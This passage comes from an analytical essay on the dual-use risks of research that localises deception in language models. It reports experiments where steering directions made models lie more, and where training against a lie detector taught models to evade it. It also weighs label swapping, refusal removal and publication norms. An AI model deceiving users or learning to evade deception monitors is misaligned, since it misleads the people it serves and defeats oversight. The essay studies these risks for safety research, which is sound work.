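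Luikham (2026) provides stronger evidence in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*. Luikham tested Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a larger model that doesn't write out a separate reasoning trace. The test prompts gave the model an incentive to deceive but didn't instruct it to. The steering directions came from separate prompts that told the model to lie or to be honest. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for fabrication (saying something false) and for omission (leaving out something that matters). Luikham also rated 120 responses by hand and agreed with the judge on whether a response was deceptive in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission.

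| Study and measure | Unsteered | Steered away from deception | Steered towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava, deception rate | 63.0% | 51.9% | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, lies about facts | 0% | Not reported | 40% |
| Wang and colleagues, liar score in role play | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Luikham, fabrication score | 6.2 | 1.3 | 84.8 |
| Luikham, omission score | 49.7 | 17.4 | 75.5 |

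The rows use different scales, so effect sizes can't be compared across studies. But in each study that tried both signs, one increased deception and the other reduced it.

Luikham also tested random directions as a check on suppression. Among responses that had been fabrications, a random push made an average of 35% honest, compared with 97% for the real direction. Disturbing the model can evidently account for a fair part of an apparent gain in honesty, but it is a much less plausible explanation for a rise in the fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8.

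Reversing an intervention that reduces deception doesn't always increase deception as reliably. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, a small model, using transcoders, which break a layer's computation into features that people can label. They identified ten features connected with secrecy and concealment. Turning these down ended deception in every deceptive case. Turning them up made only 21% of the non-deceptive cases deceptive, and it made half of the deceptive cases non-deceptive. They tested only one strength, so a smaller increase might have worked better. They also used an odd definition of deception, counting the model as deceptive if it kept a word secret as instructed, which many people would call obedience.

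In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) found a direction that distinguished lies from honest answers very well, even across model families, but could not use it to make a model lie or tell the truth. Adding it to an honest run produced incoherent text and no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from a deceptive run didn't restore the truth in any of eight. The test was very small, and a failure at one strength or position doesn't rule out success at another. In a pilot for *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026), adding a "dishonesty" direction also had negligible or inconsistent effects, so the researchers revised how they set its strength.

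This is probably because a direction can be good for detecting a property without being good for changing it. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports an example from work on hallucination, where models make up facts about things that don't exist. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, without error, whether a name was fake. But steering along the classifier's direction hardly changed the model's behavior, and the direction that did make it decline to answer was a poor detector. Luikham found something similar for deception. When the model wasn't instructed to deceive, probes that read its activations at the end of the prompt had a balanced accuracy of 53%, little better than guessing. Directions taken from that same position nevertheless steered best.

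Localisation research produces both tools for reading a model and possible tools for controlling it, which matters for the dual-use argument. The classifiers that predict commitment points only read the model, and there is no particular reason to expect that someone could turn them into controls. The heads and the steering direction are more worrying, because Merrill and Srivastava chose the heads by their estimated effect on the deceptive sentence, and the direction has already changed the model's behaviour in one sense.

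Even so, commitment points may not give someone a better direction than cruder methods do. Luikham also derived directions from uninstructed deception, the kind that Merrill and Srivastava collect. These raised the fabrication score to only 45.9, compared with 84.8 for directions from the cruder data, which came from a model following orders to lie. For omission, the directions from uninstructed deception did slightly better, scoring 87.8 against 75.5.

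Steering experiments therefore support premise 2 in one sense of "better" deception, because steering can make some models deceive more often. They don't support the claim that the lies become more convincing. None of these studies tested whether people believed the steered answers, and Luikham found that the text became less coherent at higher strengths. Steering may also make lies harder to detect. Wang and colleagues describe cases in which the written reasoning reached an honest answer and the model then gave a deceptive one, so a reader who trusted the reasoning would miss the lie. They give examples but no rate. Reversing the sign of Merrill and Srivastava's own direction would probably raise the deception rate, but this is an inference from what happened in the larger models.

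### Training a model against a detector

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. If a developer rewards a model for low scores on a deception detector, the scores may fall because the model has become honest or because it has learned to evade the detector.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested which of these happens. They built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a question about them, and two answers, one truthful and one that contradicts the facts. They used 5% of the examples to train a lie detector, which was a probe on a model's activations, and the rest to train the model itself, usually the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

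The experiment imitates a company that wants an honest model but can't afford to check everything. Cheap raters prefer a lie when they don't notice it. Expensive raters do notice, but they look only at the answers that the detector flags. Cundy and Gleave represented this with a reward of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie that it catches. They then turned the rewards into choices between the two answers with a standard formula:

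$$P(\text{rater prefers the lie}) = \frac{e^{R_{\text{lie}}}}{e^{R_{\text{lie}}} + e^{R_{\text{truth}}}}$$

An undetected lie beats the truth $e^2/(e^2 + e^1) \approx 73\%$ of the time. A detected lie beats it about 12% of the time by the same formula, although Cundy and Gleave report 5%. The highest-reward policy is therefore to lie without being caught, and the experiment tests whether training produces it.

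The results depended heavily on the training method. Under group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to each question, a second model trained on the raters' choices scores them, and the higher-scoring answers become more likely. This gives the model many chances to find a lie that the detector misses. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, these models lied more than 85% of the time, and nearly all of their lies escaped the detector used in training. Under direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the fixed pairs of answers and doesn't write its own during training. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates. Before any of this training, the Llama model lied in about 22% of its answers.

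If the detector catches 70% of lies, raters prefer the lie in roughly $0.3 \times 0.73 + 0.7 \times 0.12 \approx 30\%$ of pairs. Most of the labels therefore favoured honesty, yet the model still ended up lying almost every time. Cundy and Gleave attribute this to GRPO giving the model direct feedback on which particular answers fool the detector, so it can specialise in those.

They identify three factors that favour honesty. The first is a detector that catches more lies, which leaves the model fewer successful ones to learn from. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, one GRPO model lied in only 8% of its answers. The second is less exploration during training, which is the advantage of DPO. The third is a stronger penalty for moving away from an honest reference model (usually called KL, or Kullback–Leibler, regularisation). With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong enough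 penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies about 90% of the time.

Evasion made the answers increasingly degenerate as the penalty weakened, until they all followed the same stock formula. Such a formula might get past a probe, but a person who read a few of the answers would soon notice it. In one case that Cundy and Gleave examined closely, evasion was also incomplete. Many of the model's lies scored below the alarm threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught them but caused more false alarms. Cundy and Gleave also recommend keeping a separate detector out of training, which might help a developer notice the change.

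A later study, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), also found that training against deception detectors can lead to honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

Asking a model to hide its lies seems to achieve much less than training it to. When Nyoma instructed two models to make their lies sound natural and avoid suspicion, a measure computed from their activations still separated every lie from the matching truthful answer. This result is only loosely relevant to the worry that a model could evade a detector it has read about, since the models were told to fool the user and were told nothing about how the detector worked. The tests were also small, covering 24 facts for one model and 11 for the other.

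Cundy and Gleave's detector reads the activations at the end of a finished answer. A commitment detector would instead score sentences in the middle of a reasoning trace, and nobody appears to have trained a model against one. A model trained this way might learn to evade the detector. Cundy and Gleave's detector had an AUROC of 0.993, whereas the best commitment classifier reached 0.755 in an unfamiliar setting. A classifier of that quality would miss most commitment points if it were set to raise few false alarms, and the GRPO models learned to evade detection because some of their lies were missed. The comparison is rough, since the lie detector judges whole answers on familiar material and the commitment classifier judges single sentences on unfamiliar material. Still, the commitment classifiers look more suitable for monitoring a model than for training it.

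Training that penalised commitment points might also produce more traces in which the deception rate climbs gradually, without making the model more honest. This outcome has no counterpart in Cundy and Gleave's experiment.

The best evidence that deception can become harder to detect comes from training a model against a detector, which can have this effect even when the developer wants the opposite. The evidence that such training makes deception more frequent needs a qualification, because the reward scheme already rewarded undetected lies. If the raters had preferred the truth whenever they saw it, the model would have had much less to gain by evading the detector. The experiment did not measure whether people found the evasive lies convincing. It is still an inference that commitment detectors would fail in the same way, and that reasoning models would behave like the small chat models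 that Cundy and Gleave trained. They tried three model sizes, from 1 to 8 billion parameters, and found no clear trend.

### Swapping the labels on the data

Someone could also misuse the corpus of traces without a detector or any intervention on activations. Deception mining produces an honest and a deceptive trace for each situation. Preference training uses pairs like these, with a label marking which trace is better, so labelling the deceptive traces as better could train a model to deceive.

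Nothing in the pair itself determines which one that is. Suppose the training method gives the traces scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ and adjusts the model so that the preferred one scores higher. In the formula that Cundy and Gleave use, the probability of preferring $A$ depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The same pairs can push a model towards honesty or deception, because swapping the labels reverses the sign of the difference that training tries to increase. This is true of any dataset that labels good and bad behaviour, so it doesn't by itself make localised data special.

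Localisation could make training labels more precise. Two traces from the same situation differ almost everywhere, and a label on the whole trace doesn't show which difference mattered. Measuring the deception rate at individual sentences narrows this down. A model trained on the decisive sentences might learn more from each example, whether the labels reward honesty or deception.

Work on mathematics shows that localised labels can become training data. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft language model, describes a search for "pivotal tokens", single tokens that sharply raise or lower the chance of a correct solution. The procedure repeatedly divides a solution until it finds the token responsible for a change in that chance, much as counterfactual localisation narrows in on a sentence. The researchers then made pairs in which they marked a token that raised the chance of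 success as preferred and one that lowered it as rejected. They believe that training on these pairs improved the model.

*Cliff Tokens* (2026) shows in more detail what such training changes. It compares how likely three small models were, before and after training, to write tokens that trigger failure in mathematical reasoning. Where a model had been uncertain, every version of the training made the harmful token less likely. Where a model had given that token a 99.9% probability, no version changed the probability by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. If the same holds for deception, localised data would have most effect in situations where the model might or might not deceive, which are the only situations that deception mining keeps.

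Both of those studies train models towards the better choice. The closest precedent for training towards the worse one comes from work on coding agents. Luo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Speculative Reasoning Improves Long Horizon Agents*, studied speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. They located the points in an agent's reasoning where it settles on a decision, built pairs of better and worse ways to frame that decision, and trained the draft model to prefer the worse framing.

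The purpose was harmless. When the draft model makes a bad proposal, the large model rejects it and writes the decision itself, which reduces numerical errors in how the system stores the text. On a benchmark of difficult software tasks, the success rate rose from 60.6% to 67.6% for one large model and from 67.8% to 71.8% for another. For the dual-use argument, this shows only that training on reversed labels at decision points is an ordinary use of existing methods. The large model never learned the worse choices, and the decisions were about code and had nothing to do with misleading anyone.

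No one seems to have published the same experiment with localised deception data. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on their corpus but didn't use it to train a language model to be either more or less deceptive.

Cundy and Gleave's experiment gives some idea of what to expect for whole answers, because their raters preferred an undetected lie about 73% of the time. Models trained with DPO lied somewhat more as the detector got worse and more of the labels favoured lies. Before DPO, Cundy and Gleave had also trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, and this barely changed how often it lied, even when many of those answers were lies. So labels that favour deception don't automatically produce a deceptive model. But the labels in this experiment were mixed, and if every label favoured the lie, the signal would be much stronger than in the conditions where most labels favoured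 the truth.

Some features of the corpus also limit what a model could learn from a version with the labels swapped. Many deceptive traces have no single decisive sentence to train on. The deceptive acts are also narrow. The swapped Maze Guide traces would teach a model to recommend longer routes, but it is unclear whether that would make it more dishonest in other settings, such as sales. Small models wrote all of the traces, so a larger model trained on them might pick up their clumsy reasoning along with their choices.

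The argument that swapped labels could make deception worse is therefore weaker than the same argument about steering or training against a detector. It also concerns only how often a model deceives, since the labels don't show which lies would convince a victim or escape a detector. The labels can be reversed by simple arithmetic, but the idea that localised labels would produce more deception than ordinary pairs is a guess based on results in mathematics and coding.

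## Whether publication helps misusers more than overseers

Even if someone can use localisation findings for deception, publishing them does harm only if misusers gain something they didn't already have. Premise 3 concerns this gain, and premise 4 concerns how the harm compares with what overseers gain from the same publication. Experiments on models alone can't settle either premise, because both depend on who would read the work and what else those people could do.

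*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that determine whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after the argument over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first released only in part, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision drew on computer security, where researchers usually publish software flaws once the vendor has had time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe doubt that the critics' arguments carry over to AI.

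The framework covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of open science. An appendix suggests extending it to people who do harm through negligence, which would include a developer who trains an evasive model by accident.

### What misusers would gain

Publication matters less if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. A misuser who wants a deceptive model hardly needs to discover anything, because telling a model to lie often works. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) used written instructions to make 31 open models lie about trivia they knew. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) got three models to deny basic facts with short prompts that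 assigned them a role, such as a flat-earther. They argue that publishing these prompts adds no risk, since most people could have written them. The models that Merrill and Srivastava studied deceived when given only an incentive and a list of actions that allowed deception.

Publication therefore gives little help to someone who only wants a model to deceive more often. It still helps slightly, because the alternative is to tell the model outright to defraud people. Some models refuse that instruction, and anyone who inspects the prompt can read it.

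Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately exclude the common defence that another group would soon publish the same thing or that the paper adds little to existing work. They advise researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. By that rule, Merrill and Srivastava couldn't defend their release by pointing out that *Thought Anchors* had already described the sampling method. The rule makes sense for a field choosing its norms, but it is less useful for estimating uplift, because the earlier paper is already public.

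Attackers must also be able to understand and apply the work. This depends on whether they would read it, what else they would need, and how easily defensive knowledge converts into an attack. A fraudulent car seller is unlikely to read about attention heads. For someone who does, the release is fairly complete, since it includes code and labelled data as well as the paper. Steering looks easiest to convert, since that takes a change of sign in the steering direction, although nobody has published a test of this with the direction in question.

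Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". For localisation the zone is probably narrow, since most people who can patch a model's attention heads could also retrain it to lie.

Cost is the best argument for a larger uplift. The sampling behind the corpus took

$$24 \text{ processors} \times 6 \text{ weeks} \times 168 \text{ hours per week} \approx 24{,}000 \text{ processor-hours}$$

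and a misuser who downloads the result pays none of it. At an assumed rental price of one dollar an hour, the saving is about $24,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded company or criminal group.

Few misusers would need the whole corpus, though. It covers four models in five settings, so each model took about 1,200 processor-hours per setting on average, or two days on the same machines. Someone who wanted only honest and deceptive traces to train on could skip most of that computation, because the search sampled more than 700 continuations for every trace it kept. The release mainly saves the computation needed for the sentence-level labels, whose value for training a deceptive model is untested. A misuser would probably also want a stronger model than any of the four, and would have to repeat the sampling to get deception rates for it.

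Publication helps misusers more with evasion, because training a model against a detector seems to hide its lies much better than simply asking it to hide them. To train against a detector, a developer has to know what overseers measure and preferably have a working copy of the detector, and publication can supply both. For now, evasion would do little harm, because the commitment classifiers are too weak for an overseer to rely on.

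### What overseers would gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge. Shevlane and Dafoe observed in 2020 that large technology companies such as Facebook employ many AI researchers and are often the most likely to discover a relevant defence themselves. The same is true of the companies that build today's leading models, for which 24,000 processor-hours is a small amount of computing. University groups and small institutes gain more from the corpus, because the same amount, about six weeks on 24 processors, is a serious commitment for them. The paper adds little as a warning, since researchers already knew that models deceive.

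The remaining factors are how many more people would work on a defence, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to spread. These factors favour publishing software flaws, because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. But many misuses of AI exploit social habits that nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Mainly because such habits are hard to change, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases.

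Deception by a company's own model is closer to the software case, because the company has the reasoning trace and the activations and can install one monitor that protects every user. But when a fraudster runs the model, the trace and activations stay on the fraudster's computer. The victim sees only the sales talk, so a detector of commitment points can't help them.

Whether publication helps misusers more than overseers therefore depends on who controls the deceiving model. Publication helps a developer who wants an honest model, but it does almost nothing to protect the victims of a developer who wants a deceptive one. The malicious developer also gains little from the paper, so this isn't a strong argument for secrecy. Still, better oversight tools can't make up for whatever help that developer does get.

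### How well deception detectors work now

The benefit to overseers also depends on whether detectors work. Recent evaluations are mostly discouraging, and some earlier results proved weaker when rechecked. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the figure to 73.2%.

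*Did you lie?* also compares lies that models were instructed to tell with lies that they were trained to tell. For the trained lies, the researchers made 13 models, each with a hidden habit, such as inventing academic citations, that it was trained to deny when asked. They checked that each model's reasoning trace admitted the habit that its answers denied. The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 0.5.

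| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the model's reply when asked whether it lied | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a separate model that read the reasoning trace, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The researchers had kept only examples whose traces revealed the hidden belief, which favours a detector that reads them. Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one tool among several in an audit, but they don't think current ones can support confident claims about what a model believes. All four detectors did better on more capable models when the lies were instructed, but it is unknown whether that holds for trained lies.

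Different kinds of deception also call for different detectors. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* tested probes on ten datasets of answers from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. To make such a probe, researchers run the same factual statements through the model under two instructions, one to be honest and one to be deceptive, and train a classifier to tell the resulting activations apart. With a standard pair of instructions, the mean AUROC was 0.689. The researchers then tried dozens of other pairs, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, evasion or concealment. The best general probe raised the mean to 0.721, while choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

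The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each winner after seeing the scores, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck. But luck doesn't explain the whole gain. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one in 12 cases out of 16. An overseer rarely knows the kind in advance, because a deceptive model doesn't reveal it.

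Some probes track something other than deception. In the same study, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson truthfully admitted that the company had known about a software problem. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, perhaps because a loyal spokesperson would have lied. In September 2026, Von Klinski and colleagues systematically tested eight earlier probes for such confusions, and every probe failed at least one test. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer obeyed it. Nearly all the probes did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned to recognise obedience rather than truth.

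Von Klinski and colleagues also built a new probe, adding training examples that instructed the model to answer falsely, so that it could not both obey and tell the truth. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 on all three models when they played characters who denied basic facts. This is the best result in the recent evaluations, though the researchers designed the training data with their own tests in mind and expect other confusions to remain.

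The improvement matters as much to the dual-use argument as the failures do, because it came from better training data. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* provides similar evidence. Probes trained on part of an evaluation dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, though some may have learned quirks of the data. The activations evidently contain a usable signal, but overseers lack training data varied enough to isolate it. A public corpus with five settings and mechanical labels addresses that need.

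It can't meet the whole need, because researchers don't yet have enough examples of deception that they can confidently label as strategic, as Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a model acts because of the false belief it expects to cause. They contrast a poker player who bluffs with an opossum that plays dead by instinct and a stick insect that looks like a twig. A detector that works on reflexive deception might miss the strategic kind. A model playing a role is especially hard to label, because it may only be doing what the role requires.

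The corpus doesn't show whether the models deceived strategically or by reflex, because Merrill and Srivastava put them into roles and labelled their acts, not their motives. Changing what the other party knows could help show which it was. If a seller kept concealing an oil leak from a buyer who had already found it, the concealment would look more like a reflex than a strategy. Until someone runs such tests, how much the corpus can teach overseers about strategic deception is uncertain. The distinction doesn't matter to a fraudster, who can use either kind of deception to cheat customers.

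### Weighing the parts of a release separately

Premise 4 concerns limits, which may apply to only some parts of a release. Shevlane and Dafoe recommend comparing the options part by part, because ideas, code, data and trained models each help different people. For localisation, the comparison is roughly as follows.

| Output | What a misuser gains | What an overseer gains |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of restarting a trace | Very little, as it is already public | Very little, for the same reason |
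| Code and settings | Less engineering work | A way to check the results and add new settings |
| The corpus | Up to 24,000 processor-hours, and pairs whose labels someone could swap | The same hours, and varied training data |
| Selected heads and a steering direction | A starting point for reversed steering in the same models | A way to study suppression |
| A trained commitment detector | Something to train a model against | A weak alarm that may improve |

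Withholding the corpus would reduce the probability of harm only slightly ($\Delta p$ in premise 4), because misusers have easier ways to make a model deceive. The lost benefit ($\Delta B$) would be modest but fairly certain, since smaller research groups would lose data they can't easily replace. On current evidence, the case for withholding the corpus looks weak. There is a stronger case for caution with a trained detector, because nothing else gives a misuser the same help in evading detection.

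That judgement could change as the tools improve. Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to assess a whole line of work and the methods likely to follow from it, because the weaknesses of one paper may not last. Some people dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its output was hard to direct, but this soon began to change with later models. If commitment detectors become good enough for companies to rely on, both the benefit of having one and the harm of evading it will grow.

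### Three precedents

The best-known reversal of a safety tool comes from chemistry. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes a thought experiment for a security conference that became a computational demonstration. Software at the drug company where Urbina worked used toxicity data to avoid harmful molecules, and the team had it look for toxic ones instead. The software proposed 40,000 substances, including known chemical weapons, in under six hours on an ordinary computer, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

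Steering a model toward or away from deception closely resembles using software to find or avoid toxic molecules, since the same knowledge serves both purposes and switching between them is easy. The two differ more in how much they help a misuser. Someone looking for new toxic molecules has few easy alternatives to such software, whereas someone who wants a model to lie can usually tell it to. A chemical weapon could also do far more harm than a dishonest AI sales assistant. Deception looks worse in one respect, because a deceptive model is ready to use, while a proposed molecule is harmless until someone makes it.

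The debate over who should have deepfake detectors better shows how access to a detector can help people evade it. Journalists and online platforms need tools that recognise fake images, recordings and text, but each additional user is another source from which a forger might get a copy to practise against. Shevlane and Dafoe cite work on Grover, a model that writes fake news articles and can help detect them. When Grover's developers used the detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector was trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe treat this as a reason not to make such detectors freely available. They add that even an accurate detector may go unused, since checking telephone calls for fake voices could require surveillance and would flag some ordinary conversations.

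This analogy holds well for a malicious developer, who can test a model against a published detector as often as necessary, but less well for a company overseeing its own model. A platform that checks a suspicious video has only the video, whereas the company also has the model's activations and controls its training. The company can publish its method and keep the detector itself private, although the method would help others build a similar detector to practise on.

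People have also used interpretability findings about how chat models refuse harmful requests to remove those refusals from open models. Of the three precedents, this one has the most similar mechanism, and it shows that people do reverse safety findings when they want the result. However, the incentive was stronger than it would be for a deception finding, because removing refusals gives users answers that the model would otherwise withhold. Reversing a deception finding mostly gives them behaviour they could already get by instructing the model.

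### The dispute over publishing interpretability research

In 2023, researchers argued about whether to publish interpretability work at all. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) supports the field but argues that anyone who understands AI systems well enough to make them significantly more powerful should keep that understanding private. Soares proposes a network of researchers across organisations who share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance the most capable systems. Soares thought that the field was not yet close to such insights and that closure would slow its growth, but expected secrecy to become necessary before the research had succeeded in making AI safe.

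Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan proposed a case-by-case test in April 2023. It compares how much a piece of work would help researchers make AI safe with how much it would help them make AI more capable. Researchers would publish widely when the danger is low and start with a few trusted people when it is high. *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* (McKernon and Shovelain, 2023) also endorses selective sharing but is more cautious, advising some researchers to choose safer topics. McKernon and Shovelain think it is safer to work out what an AI values than what it plans, because developers could use knowledge of its planning to improve the AI.

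The strongest reply is that secrecy does more harm than it prevents. One reader who responded to Soares's post argued that people underestimate this harm because they imagine interpretability as a search for a single great insight. If it consists largely of tools, the reader argued, those tools improve only when thousands of people use them, complain about them and fix them. This reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if it meant everyone could easily look inside their models. Others argued that interpretability has far fewer researchers than the effort to make AI more powerful, so anything that attracts more of them is valuable.

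The two sides also disagreed about the facts. McKernon and Shovelain quote Hobbhahn and Chan's observation that two papers on improving models had cited an interpretability finding as a core motivation. They also point to DeepMind's work on how a model's size should grow with the computing power available. That work led to a better model, but many researchers wouldn't call it interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay defending the field, counts sustained study of attention mechanisms as interpretability and credits it with several fundamental improvements. How often interpretability has advanced AI therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

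All of this concerns general capability, meaning how well models perform at any task, and little of it concerns deception. The argument about the harm of secrecy still applies, because deception detectors also need many people to test them, and outsiders found the threshold problem in the 2025 probe. The arguments about capability mostly don't apply, because knowing where a small model decides to hide an oil leak won't make models much better at science or programming. A test based only on capability would therefore clear the corpus for release without anyone asking whether a misuser might swap its labels.

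Capability becomes relevant if researchers extend the method. Merrill and Srivastava suggest using it to study wrong solutions, hallucinations and unsafe plans as well as deception. Someone who can find the sentence where a solution goes wrong can try to train the mistake away, much as the Phi-4 researchers did with single tokens. That could make models more capable in general, which is the risk Soares had in mind.

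## What oversight framing says and what it can do

Researchers who publish on deception in language models often add a few sentences about how someone might misuse their work. They differ a good deal in which danger they name and how they propose to address it.

### What the authors write

Merrill and Srivastava discuss misuse in two places. Near the end of their main text, they concede that methods like theirs could "reveal what makes deception more reliable". They reply in a single sentence that they present the method as oversight and will restrict how people may use the corpus. (The printed sentence presents it "as an oversight", which seems to be missing a word.)

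According to an appendix, the documentation for the release describes intended uses in auditing, evaluation and mitigation, along with limitations and misuse risks. The appendix frames the release around "detecting, localizing, and suppressing" deception rather than eliciting or improving it. It also states that the traces come from artificial settings and contain no personal data, and that the release includes no modified models.

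Using artificial data and withholding modified models do little to prevent misuse. Artificial data protects people's privacy, but someone could swap its labels as easily as those on real conversations. The experiments didn't produce any modified models, so there were none to withhold.

Elsewhere in the paper, Merrill and Srivastava call commitment signals "mechanistically manipulable" and suggest that future work develop ways to "detect or steer" commitments. Both phrases could cover strengthening a commitment as well as suppressing it.

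The impact statement in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* ends with four recommendations for organisations that use probes. They should decide which kinds of deception concern them, combine probes with other safeguards, keep checking the probes as conditions change, and avoid relying too much on any single method. This is sensible advice about two of the statement's three concerns, false confidence and incomplete coverage. It does much less about the third, that published methods could help someone train a model to evade probes, because a person doing this deliberately won't follow advice on good monitoring. Regular checks might reveal a model that learned evasion by accident, but only if the people checking have another way to know which answers are lies.

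The study's experiments support the advice to choose a target. On one dataset, in which models faced pressure to lie about facts, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A probe designed for lying under pressure reached 0.697, although the researchers picked it after seeing the scores.

Wang and colleagues list a framework that "reliably induces or suppresses strategic deception" as a single contribution. They mention dual use once, in their conclusion, and attribute it to reasoning models rather than to their own method. As a remedy, they suggest monitoring and control with the same family of techniques they used to make a model lie. They describe no safeguard for the release.

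Cundy and Gleave worry that their paper could alert well-meaning developers to the advantages of training with a lie detector. But they argue that it is better to discuss risky training methods openly than inside a few companies.

They also recommend conditions for safer use, based on the three factors that favoured honesty in their experiments, and specify that the detector should catch more than 90% of lies. But they aren't sure the advice will hold for the largest models, because developers of reasoning models have been weakening the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model, and a larger model may learn from fewer successful lies.

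The ethics statement by von Klinski and colleagues is about the harmful answers that their role-playing prompts produce, including Holocaust denial. They argue that the prompts are too simple to add any risk and hope developers will change how they train models. They don't discuss whether someone could train a model against their new probe, although it did best in their tests and they have published their code.

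Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025), in *But what is your honest answer?*, state the reversal problem most directly. They steer a small model towards honesty to produce a second version of each answer, then show both versions to a larger model that judges whether the original was manipulative. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that someone could reverse the honesty direction to promote dishonesty, or use their dataset of manipulative answers as a recipe. They consider the release beneficial on balance because the manipulation is subtle and comes from small models.

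The point about size is reasonable, since a fraudster could get more persuasive text from a larger model. The point about subtlety is weaker, because the study starts from the observation that judges are least reliable when dishonesty is subtle. Human annotators also had difficulty. They ranked the deliberately manipulative answer as worse than the ordinary one 77% of the time, but they agreed little on individual examples (0.23 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Eshuijs and colleagues could have given the better reason that their method needs only one training example to find a direction, so someone who wanted a dishonest direction could probably make their own.

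| Paper | Risk named | Safeguard or reply | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Srivastava | The method could show what makes deception more reliable | Oversight framing, documentation and limits on use | Tests of suppression, but none of the framing |
| *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* | Evasion, false confidence and incomplete coverage | Four recommendations for organisations using probes | Targeted probes often do better, but the study didn't test evasion |
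| Wang and colleagues | "Dual-use potential" of reasoning models | Monitoring and control with similar methods | Steering made answers somewhat more honest |
| Cundy and Gleave | Developers may adopt a risky training method | Open discussion and conditions for safer use | Experiments on small models support the conditions |
| von Klinski and colleagues | Harmful answers from role-playing models | The prompts are too simple to add risk | The prompts are a sentence or so long |
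| Eshuijs and colleagues | A reversed direction, or a dataset reused as a recipe | The manipulation is subtle and the models are small | The model has 2 billion parameters, but judges struggle with subtle manipulation |

Of the six, only Cundy and Gleave tested their safeguards against the harm they were worried about. They tested what happens when a developer follows their advice, but not whether developers will follow it.

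### Four things framing might do

Oversight framing might direct readers towards good uses, shape which experiments researchers run, set norms for later work, or reassure reviewers. It could have any one of these effects without the others.

There is little evidence that framing controls how readers use a method. In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced a way of finding directions in a model's activations, which they presented as an approach to AI transparency. The same year, Azaria and Mitchell published a dataset of true and false statements in a paper on detecting when a model's output is false. Wang and colleagues used both to make a reasoning model lie. They did this to study deception, so it isn't a case of misuse, but it shows how easily a method can be used for a purpose that its original presentation doesn't suggest. Other researchers used the same two sources to build lie detectors,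 including the probes in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The original presentation may have encouraged them, or they may have already wanted to detect lies and found the material useful. Nobody appears to have tested the effect of framing by giving readers the same method under different descriptions and comparing what they do with it.

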